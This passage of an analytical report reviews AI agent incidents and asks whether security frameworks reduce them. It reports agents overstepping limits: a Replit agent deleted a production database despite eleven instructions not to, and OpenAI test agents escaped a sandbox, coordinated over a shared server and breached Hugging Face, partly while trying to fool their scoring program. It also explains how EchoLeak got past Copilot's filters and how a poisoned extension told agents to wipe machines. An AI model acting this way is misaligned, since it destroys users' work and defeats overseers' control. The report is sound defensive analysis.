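@IT also describes an accident on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was using Replit's agent in July 2025 when it wiped his production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. Lemkin had frozen all changes and told the agent 11 times, in plain language, not to make any. The agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

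This incident best illustrates AWS's point that an instruction to a model isn't a deterministic control. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete tables, the database would have rejected the command regardless of what the agent decided. No attacker was involved, so even a perfect prompt injection filter would not have prevented the deletion.

Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* relays a Swedish newspaper's report that the finished season of the reality show The Challenge Sverige vanished shortly after the production company gave an AI agent access to its server. The backup system had failed too, so the company has to recut the season from raw footage, and the broadcast has moved from 22 November 2026 to 2027. The broadcaster, TV4, blames human factors. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire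 edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so the agent's role is unconfirmed.

In November, a University of Chicago law professor asked Anthropic's Claude to update some page numbers and went to lunch. Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

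The professor had a working backup and lost an afternoon at most, while the television company, which didn't have one, lost months of work. Backups aren't among the ten shared controls compared earlier, presumably because vendors regard them as ordinary IT. They may belong there, since an agent can delete things much faster than a person can intervene. According to the same article, an agent deleted a company's whole database in nine seconds in April. Experienced developers tend to watch an agent and interrupt it when it goes wrong, but that doesn't help at such speed. The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to delete the backups.

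### A poisoned update to Amazon Q

In July 2025, a real attacker added malicious code to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a coding assistant that developers install in their editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the attacker used a credential in the company's build system that had overly broad permissions, and that the code went out automatically in the next release. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the code directed the AI agent on the developer's machine to wipe that machine and the developer's cloud resources.

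AWS found that the code had reached customers but couldn't run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on their systems. The attacker's mistake, rather than any control, kept the harm close to zero. Attackers have used AI agents on developers' machines more successfully elsewhere. @IT describes an attack through Nx, a tool for managing large code projects, in which malicious code used local AI agents to search for access tokens and keys, which were then sent off the machine.

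AWS failed to enforce least privilege and to check what went into the release. Both are ordinary precautions for software companies, with or without agents. Google's paper and NVIDIA's recipe had come out two months earlier, but AWS didn't need either to see that a build credential shouldn't be able to change the product. AWS later published its own advice to secure every component of an agent during development.

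Customers could also have reduced their risk. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the compromised release to 17 July and its discovery to 23 July. A company that waited a week before installing updates, in line with OWASP's advice to introduce new versions gradually, would never have installed it, but would also get security fixes a week late. Running the agent in a sandbox, with an account that couldn't delete cloud resources, would have limited the damage without delaying fixes.

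### Flaws that researchers found first

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could email an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, the answer could send confidential data to the outsider without anyone clicking anything. The web address of an automatically loaded image carried the data out, a risk that Google's paper warns about.

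Microsoft had three defences in the way, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. It missed the email because the text read like a request to a human colleague.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link.
- A fixed list limited the addresses from which the application could load images. One Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through it.

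The list is the most worrying of these for the frameworks because it is a deterministic control outside the model, the kind AWS says should come first. It worked as written, but the attacker used an approved service as a confused deputy. The invoice assistant could have the same problem if its network rules let it contact only the company's accounting service, but that service creates a preview of any link it receives. The assistant could then, in effect, contact the whole web.

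The case also shows why even independent layers help less against a determined attacker than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Aim Security's researchers found a way past one layer, kept it, and went to work on the next, instead of sending random attacks. When an attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, each extra layer adds to the work of getting through rather than multiplying it.

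Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, outside research, so they overstate it when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed its servers in May, and the public learned about it in June. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024 that could also send out data from a user's inbox in a link, though the user had to click on it. Microsoft fixed that earlier flaw in July 2024, and Aim Security found EchoLeak about six months later.

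The flaw was older than both Google's paper and NVIDIA's recipe. Customers could have done little about it anyway, because Copilot is a finished service and Microsoft operates its safety systems. Having the agent inherit the employee's permissions, as Microsoft advises, wouldn't have prevented the leak, since the employee was entitled to see the data. Copilot could have had access to fewer files, but it would have been less useful.

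Researchers have also found flaws in AWS's coding assistants. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that some commands could run without human confirmation when a user had the assistant read a malicious file. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that could allow commands in a project's configuration files to run when a developer opened the project. AWS says the developer first had to mark the project as trusted. SC Media reports that the commands ran without consent and could have exposed the developer's cloud credentials. Both accounts may be right, because a developer can agree to trust a project without realising that this lets it run commands.

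NVIDIA's red team had already identified configuration files as a danger, but it advises stopping the agent from changing them. That wouldn't have worked in this case, because the malicious file would have arrived with the project. Opening the project inside an isolated machine with no cloud credentials on it would have helped.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were running in a laboratory test, not in a deployment by a customer following a vendor's framework. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, so that it could see what the models were capable of.

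According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could get software only from an internal server, and they used previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials. By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

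*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other used the server as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the trouble started when agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the program that would score their work. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for the answers.

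As in EchoLeak, the weak point was a service that the agents were allowed to use. They could use it to communicate with each other, reach the internet and leave stolen credentials for other agents, so one server undid several protections. OpenAI has since removed it from that environment and now requires each test to run in a micro-VM. Many companies probably let coding agents install software through a similar internal server. Those agents will rarely try as hard to escape, but the server is equally part of the boundary that contains them.

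The agents also shared one login for the server, contrary to all four vendors' advice on agent identity. Separate logins would have made the agents' actions easier to trace but might not have stopped the attack, because an agent could have exploited the flaws from its own account.

The clearest failure was the response to warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to a test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity took the server offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and fixed the problems they had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to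 the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI had monitoring and could have stopped the test, but its responders had no rule about when to stop. Microsoft's baseline requires alerts and a plan for disabling an agent quickly, but a company could have both and still make the decision that OpenAI's responders made on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

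OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack or made it much less likely. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the recordings OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

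OpenAI reran tests and replayed records to support some of these claims, so they have more behind them than ordinary hindsight. But a cut to 1% may not be enough when so many agents are running. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would leave seven, and a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to reach Hugging Face. The cut might equally have left none, since most of the 700 joined only after they came across the message board. The claim about the alert is weakened by the fact that people received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

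Nobody independent has checked these claims. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices but published their review before seeing OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June. OpenAI did not help pay for the review but could remove non-public information from it. Wijk and colleagues say they mention every removal that was important to their conclusions.

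### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also acknowledged that their models got into real computer systems during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three companies traced this to misconfigured test environments that were still connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed another company's internal systems.

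Meta says its model didn't escape from a sandbox, which is true but not very reassuring because the model didn't need to escape. These were also laboratory tests, in which no customer was following a vendor's framework. They provide little evidence of how often a business agent would attack a third party, because the testers were measuring cyber capabilities and had presumably told the models to break into something.

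Network isolation, which NVIDIA's red team treats as mandatory, would have stopped these models if it had been switched on. The testers seem to have believed it was, a mistake anybody could make. NVIDIA's workspace design guards against this by confirming before every action that the approved rules are in force. A simpler check would be to try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run, and to cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

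### Incidents and controls compared

The table sets each case against the control that most plainly failed. "Early frameworks" means Google's paper and NVIDIA's recipe, both from May 2025.

| Incident | Type | Harm | Control that was missing, misconfigured or defeated | Frameworks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, January 2025 | Flaw found by researchers | None known | Filters and a list of approved addresses, defeated | Before the early frameworks |
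| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Real attack | None known, because the code failed to run | Least privilege, misconfigured; release checks, missing or inadequate | Early frameworks |
| Replit database, July 2025 | Accident | More than 1,200 records destroyed | Fixed limits on the database account, missing | Early frameworks |
| Kiro and Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Accident, cause disputed | 13-hour interruption, by press accounts | Least privilege, misconfigured; second approval, missing | Early frameworks and AWS's matrix |
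| Amazon Q and Kiro flaws, October 2025 and June 2026 | Flaws found by researchers | Possible exposure of cloud credentials | Human approval, missing for some commands; project trust check, inadequate | Early frameworks, then all four vendors' |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Laboratory test | Production systems breached, private code copied | Sandbox, defeated; separate identities, missing; incident response, inadequate | All four vendors' |
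| Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, disclosed in 2026 | Laboratory tests | Unauthorised access; changes to one company's systems in Meta's case | Network isolation, misconfigured | All four vendors' |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Accident, agent's role disputed | Finished edit lost, broadcast delayed to 2027 | Backup, failed; possibly least privilege | All four vendors' |

The table is poor evidence for ranking the controls, even though permissions and isolation appear in most of the rows and filters in only one. It may still be good advice for a company to spend its money on permissions, and the laboratory tests support doing so.

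One reason is that the table leaves out incidents that a control prevented. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot's classifier would have flagged a blunt version of the EchoLeak email. Microsoft may know how many blunt attacks its classifier has stopped, but outsiders don't. The table would have the same entry for a filter that stops 9,999 out of 10,000 attacks as for one that stops none.

Many incidents that did happen are also missing from the record because nobody noticed them. In October 2026, India's computer emergency agency announced that AI developers' agents had got into Indian organisations' live systems during research and evaluations. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the affected organisations had detected this. They learned of it because the developers reviewed their own records and reported what they found.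 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by late September, Tom's Guide reports. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches.

Ordinary business agents can also cause problems that are easy to miss. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that read a file of production passwords in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. The case became public because a NordLayer monitoring product recorded it. NordLayer has an interest in publicizing such cases, and it doesn't name the company, so nobody else can check the details. NVIDIA's credential proxy addresses this kind of leak by keeping real keys away from the agent.

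Companies also choose what to publish. Amazon's products appear in three rows partly because AWS issues dated bulletins about its own flaws, and a vendor that published less would look safer. The security company Manifold lists publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list had 59 incidents by 30 October, and the root cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of them. Outsiders who name the control that failed in the other incidents, about 45, are at least partly guessing.

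Disclosure took a median of 70 days in Manifold's list. If that pattern continues, more than half of the incidents since 21 August that will eventually become public had not yet done so by 30 October. This delay makes recent months look safer than they were, and a company that adopted a framework in September could mistake it for an improvement.

Incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) covers the Kiro outage, with an approximate date and five reports. The reports aren't independent, because one is Amazon's rebuttal and the press articles rely on the Financial Times. An automatic classifier has labelled AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. Someone who only counted the database's labels wouldn't see that dispute.

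Nobody knows how many agents were running either. The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times r \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of agents in use, $r$ is the share of them that have an incident in the period, and $d$ is the share of incidents that become public. Manifold's 59 reports give only the product. If 100,000 agents were running and 10% of incidents became public, about 0.6% of agents had one. With ten million agents and half of all incidents public, the figure falls to about 0.001%, roughly 500 times lower. Reports could double next year because agents became more dangerous, because companies used twice as many, or because journalists took more interest.

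Saying which control would have prevented an incident is also a judgement made in hindsight, even when the cause is well known. METR has proposed ways to make such judgements more reliable. In one, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would remove part of a model's training data and see whether the bad behaviour went away. The equivalent test for a control is to replay the incident with the control in place, as OpenAI did with some of its safeguards, but with somebody independent running the test.

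Hindsight also affects the frameworks themselves, because vendors write them partly in response to incidents, as NVIDIA did with its September 2026 platform. It would be surprising if that platform didn't address the Hugging Face attack, so crediting it for doing so would be like testing a filter on the attacks used to train it.

It is fairer to judge each framework only on incidents that came after it. Google's paper does reasonably well by this standard. It came out before seven of the eight cases in the table, and it required a person's approval for large deletions. It had been public for about two months when Replit's agent wiped Lemkin's database, and for seven months when Kiro deleted the environment at AWS.

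## Has following a framework been shown to reduce incidents?

No published study appears to compare incidents at companies that follow the NVIDIA, AWS, Google or Microsoft framework with incidents at similar companies that don't. An insurer or one of the vendors may have the records needed for this comparison. In its guide to securing companies that use AI, Microsoft reports that 47% of organisations are introducing controls specific to generative AI, but not whether those organisations have fewer incidents. Government institutes from several countries have run a joint exercise on how best to test agents, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but the exercise did not cover how companies fare with agents.

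### Permissions and reported incidents

A survey by Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access management software, comes closest to the missing comparison. A research firm interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure staff for the company in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had more privileges than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI had only the privileges its task required.

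Overall, 59% of respondents reported an incident. If every organisation fell into one of the two groups, the share with excessive privileges, $x$, satisfies

$$0.76x + 0.17(1 - x) = 0.59$$

which gives about 71%. That leaves around 60 organisations in the group with limited privileges, and about ten of them had an incident. With so few, the group's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 28%. Even 28% is far below 76%, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

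There are better explanations than the permissions themselves. Companies that give AI broad permissions probably use it for more work, so more can go wrong. Some of the companies with narrower permissions may hardly have started using AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations already had AI running in production, but Teleport's announcement says only that they had "near-term AI initiatives", and a company that is still planning its first agent can't have had an incident with it. Hindsight could also widen the gap. Investigators often find an unnecessarily broad permission after an incident, so a manager who would have called the permissions reasonable before it may call them excessive afterwards.

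Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* quotes Teleport's report as calling privilege the "single most predictive factor" it found, but a factor that predicts incidents may not cause them. Teleport also found that the organisations most confident in their AI had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones. Confidence may make people careless, as Teleport suggests, or heavy use of AI may produce both the confidence and the incidents. Heavy use could also produce both broad permissions and incidents.

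The permissions probably still explain some of the gap, since an agent can't delete a database it has no right to change. But a company that tightens its agents' permissions shouldn't expect to cut its incidents by a factor of 4.5.

Kroll, a consultancy that sells security services, reports a much smaller gap from a survey of 1,000 security decision-makers. Over two years, 89% of organisations with very low "cyber maturity" had a security incident involving AI, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Kroll concludes that good security foundations directly produce resilience, but mature organisations differ from less mature ones in many ways at once. For example, 69% of them had a central AI platform with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. More than half of the most mature organisations still had an incident, so either good security prevents fairly little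 or the survey counted some minor events.

### What the surveys counted

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, reported in April that 65% of respondents had an incident related to an AI agent in the past year. A survey it had released six days earlier, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, put the figure at 47%. That survey had a different sponsor, the agent-security company Zenity, and asked about a "security incident involving an AI agent". The 65% covers "AI agent-related incidents", which might include a duplicate payment that no attacker caused.

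A survey by the software company AvePoint, which Enterprise DNA (2026) summarises, has the highest figure.

| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | What counted | Share reporting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Teleport | 205 security and infrastructure leaders | An AI-related security incident, known or strongly suspected | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 IT and security staff | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
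| Kroll | Kroll | 1,000 security decision-makers | A security incident involving AI applications or models in two years | 76% |
| AvePoint, as Enterprise DNA reports it | AvePoint | 750 IT leaders | An agent-related security breach in the past year | 88.4% |

AvePoint's 88.4% figure is for breaches, which should be rarer than incidents. Either its respondents had an unusually high breach rate or people answering these surveys don't agree on what "breach" means. People with something to report may also be more likely to respond. *The agent security gap*, an anonymous web page from Startup Kit Arabic, reproduces a survey with an admittedly self-selected sample of 107 companies. More than half reported "an agent security incident or near-miss", which groups attacks that a control stopped with those that succeeded.

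The sponsors all sell security or data-management products. Token Security also helped write the questions for the 65% survey, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Every respondent who reported an incident in that survey said it had a material business impact. If the survey had picked up many small mistakes, some would probably have had no such impact, which suggests that the wording or the answer options steered people towards harmful events.

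Arkose Labs, another security vendor, defined a material incident more carefully, telling respondents that it included financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure. But it used this definition to ask about the future, so its finding that 97% expected such an incident within a year measures how worried people are.

Even with a good definition, a single survey can't show whether the control or the incident came first. Suppose a company loses money to a forged invoice in March, installs a payment limit in April and answers a survey in May. The results would list it as having both the control and an incident. Enough companies like that would make payment limits look harmful.

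### Does the control work?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's 65% survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown one within the past year. At least half of respondents must therefore have been in both groups:

$$68\% + 82\% - 100\% = 50\%$$

Some of them may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. Others presumably had an incomplete inventory without knowing it. A survey that asked only whether they kept an inventory would have recorded the control as present.

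The controls reported in the same survey range from blocking an agent's action to merely recording it. Two-thirds of respondents had clear guardrails that set their agents' boundaries. But when an agent oversteps its scope, 38% require human approval, 24% log the action, and only 11% block it automatically.

Short questionnaires can't measure these differences. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), for example, is based on 160 executives' answers to 12 multiple-choice questions about adoption, risks, controls and incidents. Those answers can show whether a company has a filter, but not whether the filter scans what the agent's tools return or would catch attacks like LogJack's there.

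### IBM's missing comparison group

IBM publishes the most widely quoted figures on controls and AI incidents. Its 2025 study of data breaches reported that 13% of organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI (IBM, 2025). The share lacking such controls was 92% in the 2026 edition, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026).

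To learn anything about access controls from this, we need to know how many other companies lack them too. If $L$ is the share of all companies without adequate controls, a company without them is more likely to have an AI incident than a company with them by a factor of

$$\frac{0.92 / L}{0.08 / (1 - L)}$$

If 60% of all companies lack the controls, the factor is about 7.7 and access controls look very valuable, but if 92% lack them, the factor is 1 and the controls make no visible difference. IBM's figure fits both possibilities equally well.

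We can't tell from IBM's sample which is right, because all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had a data breach of some kind (IBM, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, 2026). Comparing those whose breach involved AI with the rest would be informative, but it would still leave out the companies that avoided a breach, where the effect of good controls would be clearest.

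### Audits and certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. Auditors can certify organisations against it. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this service, the first US accreditation of an auditor for the standard came in September 2024. For the company with the invoice assistant, a certificate would show that an auditor found a procedure for assessing the assistant's risks and someone in charge of it, but the company might still have set the payment limit too high.

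The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1 specifically for agents. It has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service on AWS's marketplace. Auditors review a company's operating controls once a year and test the agent itself at least every three months. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs has the certificate, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the test scenarios came from real AI failures, including prompt injection and invented answers.

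This is better evidence than a policy document, because somebody attacked the agent and recorded what happened. But the certificate covers only the configuration the auditors tested. If a customer then connects the agent to the payment system with an administrator's password, its security risks are different. Passing a fixed set of attacks is also little evidence that an agent can resist attackers who adapt, as the tests of filters showed.

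The Cloud Security Alliance, which lists certified companies in a public registry, describes the process as independent validation, but it is only partly independent. Outside auditors such as Schellman do much of the certification work, but AIUC created the standard and, according to Schellman, is in the business of certification, auditing and insurance. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to grant them, though it also has a reason to refuse weak agents if it has to pay when they fail. A customer might therefore ask how much of any loss AIUC itself covers.

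Fortune (2025) reports AIUC's view that certified agents could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. Car insurers can calculate such a discount from decades of crash data. ElevenLabs said its certificate allowed insurers to underwrite AI-specific cover for the first time, so the claims record for such policies must be very short. A discount today would show that an insurer expects certified agents to have fewer losses, but nobody seems to have published data showing that they do.

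Insurers are beginning to receive other kinds of claims. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five insurance respondents had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year. Just over half of those clients had full cover. Some respondents complained that policies date from a "pre-AI world". If an insurer records an agent's payment error as ordinary cyber crime, or refuses the claim, it won't be able to find the case later to check whether agents with payment limits cost less to insure.

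### What developers disclose

Without an audit, a customer checking an agent's safety has to rely on what its developer publishes, which often isn't much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a peer-reviewed study, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and emails with their developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

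The gap is mostly about safety. The Index looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, or 1,350 in all, and according to its summary found nothing public for 227. The full paper reports that 135 of its 240 safety entries were blank. If those 240 are among the 1,350, the blanks make up 56% of the safety entries and only about 8% of everything else:

$$\frac{135}{240} \approx 56\% \qquad \frac{227 - 135}{1350 - 240} \approx 8\%$$

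Developers who publish no results may still run tests. They may withhold the results because they worry about helping attackers, or because their customers never ask. But a customer can't tell an agent that passed private tests from one that nobody tested. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that known security incidents or concerns were public for only five of the 30 agents. The other 25 aren't necessarily safer, because their developers may disclose less. Similarly, AWS's dated security bulletins don't show that its products are the most dangerous.

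The Index describes products as they were in 2025, and newer releases may come with more information. It also provides little information about the vendor frameworks, which consist mostly of steps for customers to take. A customer can still run an agent with excellent published test results under a shared login with no payment limit.

### Cyber Essentials

Ordinary cybersecurity has faced this problem for longer, and Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme shows how much a comparison can establish. Since 2014 it has certified organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

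The evidence for Cyber Essentials covers two of the levels that matter for agents, controls and outcomes. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 study that tested the controls and found they mitigated 99% of the internet vulnerabilities it examined. On outcomes, it cites a comparison in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later raised the figure to 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

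According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister then told an audience that the government could "now prove" that the scheme works. The claims data favour the scheme but don't prove that it works, because organisations choose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, under 1%, held a certificate. These organisations are unlikely to be typical. Certified organisations told Pye Tait that they would very probably have installed the controls anyway, and Pye Tait accepts that they may have been more inclined towards security from the start.

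Selection bias of this kind can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose the certificate does nothing at all, and that 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 30% of the others are, the two claim rates are

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 7.6\%$$

Certified firms would make 63% fewer claims, and every bit of the difference would come from who applied.

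Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, selection would produce only an 80% difference in this example. For selection alone to explain a 92% difference, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That seems like a lot, so the controls themselves probably prevent some claims, unless the insurance data have other problems. The data may be missing some claims by certified firms. These firms get £25,000 of cover free, but some already have a larger policy elsewhere and might claim on that instead, so they would never appear in the free insurer's records.

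Pye Tait estimated what would have happened without the scheme by comparing certified organisations with others. It chose this method because it was quick, rather than surveying the same organisations before and after certification or constructing an estimate from existing statistics. It surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. It didn't try to count successful attacks, because many organisations have none for years and others don't like to disclose them. Most of its results are therefore about what people believe. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls protect them against common threats.

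The results were much weaker where Pye Tait did ask about incidents. Of the users who answered a question about using Cyber Essentials to manage risks from their suppliers, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% hadn't, and 57% found it too difficult to say. On the day the evaluation came out, the minister said of organisations that require the certificate from third parties, "we know they experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation doesn't support that claim, though she may have had other data.

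In the evaluation, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common reason. These firms chose certification less out of caution than the others did. A better study would compare their claims before and after the requirement with those of similar firms whose contracts never required certification. This would remove much of the selection bias, though firms that win government work may be better run in general.

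### Which controls go with fewer claims?

Insurers have also looked at individual controls. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched companies' claims with their answers to security questionnaires. The questionnaires cover 12 main controls and the claims are from the United States, according to Guy Carpenter (2023), a Marsh McLennan business. Hardening, which here means locking down a computer's settings, ranked first. Reinsurance News lists the next four as managing privileged accounts, detecting threats on individual devices, logging and monitoring, and installing updates.

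*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed many such studies and ranked controls in a somewhat different order. Reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers consistently came first, and prompt updating, fifth in the broker's list, came second. Both authors have ties to the insurer Coalition, which gives them access to good data and an interest in what customers install. The two rankings use different categories, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a company shouldn't read much into whether a control is second or fifth.

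The size of the effect also varies widely with what a study measures. Marsh reported later that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Adam, in *ROI の定量化*, reports a study commissioned by Sophos, a security vendor that sells managed detection services. In that study, customers of such services claimed 97.5% less on average than organisations with only basic protection on their devices. The second figure measures the value of claims, and a few very large claims can dominate an average.

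These studies have the same weakness as the agent surveys in that companies describe their own controls. A company that wants cheaper insurance has a reason to overstate them. If many companies claim to have a control that isn't working, the difference in incidents between companies that report the control and those that don't shrinks, and a useful control can look less effective than it is.

### Do the results carry over to agents?

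The results for ordinary cybersecurity apply best to agents where the mechanism is the same. Management of privileged accounts ranks high in the broker's study, and it resembles all four vendors' advice to limit an agent's permissions. Restricting an account reduces the damage that can be done with it, whether by someone who steals an administrator's password or by an agent that misreads an instruction. Installing software updates promptly also protects the software around an agent, as it does any other software.

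A 92% reduction in claims from using firewalls and updates doesn't show how well an injection filter would work. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that the scheme's designers chose controls against internet attacks that use publicly known tools. Updates can permanently remove the flaws that these attacks use, but they can't do that for prompt injection.

Evidence from cyber insurance claims applies even less to mistakes that involve no attacker. Nobody had broken in when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, and many such losses would never lead to a cyber claim. A company could have all five Cyber Essentials controls and still run an agent that pays a bill again each time a reminder arrives.

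The claims comparison in Pye Tait's evaluation of Cyber Essentials uses data from 2022, eight years after the scheme started. Google and NVIDIA have already changed the advice on agents that they published in May 2025, so by the time anyone has eight years of claims data on agent frameworks, the frameworks will probably be unrecognisable.

### A study that could answer the question

A faster way would be to randomise when companies adopt the controls. Researchers would recruit companies that already run agents and want the same set of controls, such as a payment limit enforced outside the model, permissions set for each task, and an isolated machine for running code. A randomly chosen half would install the controls now, and the other half would install them a year later. Recruitment should be easier because every company eventually gets the controls. Random assignment should also make careful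 companies about equally common in both groups. The groups would be compared over the same months, so a better model released during the study would help both equally.

The researchers would need to define "incident" before the study starts. One workable definition is an action by an agent that its company had not authorised and that moved money, changed or destroyed data, revealed data to someone not entitled to it, or interrupted a service. The duplicate payment and the forged invoice would both count. An attack that a control blocked would not, though it would be worth recording separately. Reviewers who don't know which group a company is in would apply the definition to its logs.

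Both groups would need the same logging from the start. Otherwise, suppose the controls halve the true share of companies with an incident from 10% to 5%, but also come with better logs, so that companies with them notice 80% of incidents and the others notice 40%. The two groups would then report

$$5\% \times 0.8 = 4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10\% \times 0.4 = 4\%$$

and the study would conclude that the controls do nothing. To check for this, researchers could plant harmless fake incidents in both groups and see how many the companies find.

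They would also have to test that the controls work, for instance by attempting a payment above the limit. But the main comparison should keep each company in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if it never finished the installation. The companies that finish are likely to be the well-run ones, so counting only those would bring back the selection bias.

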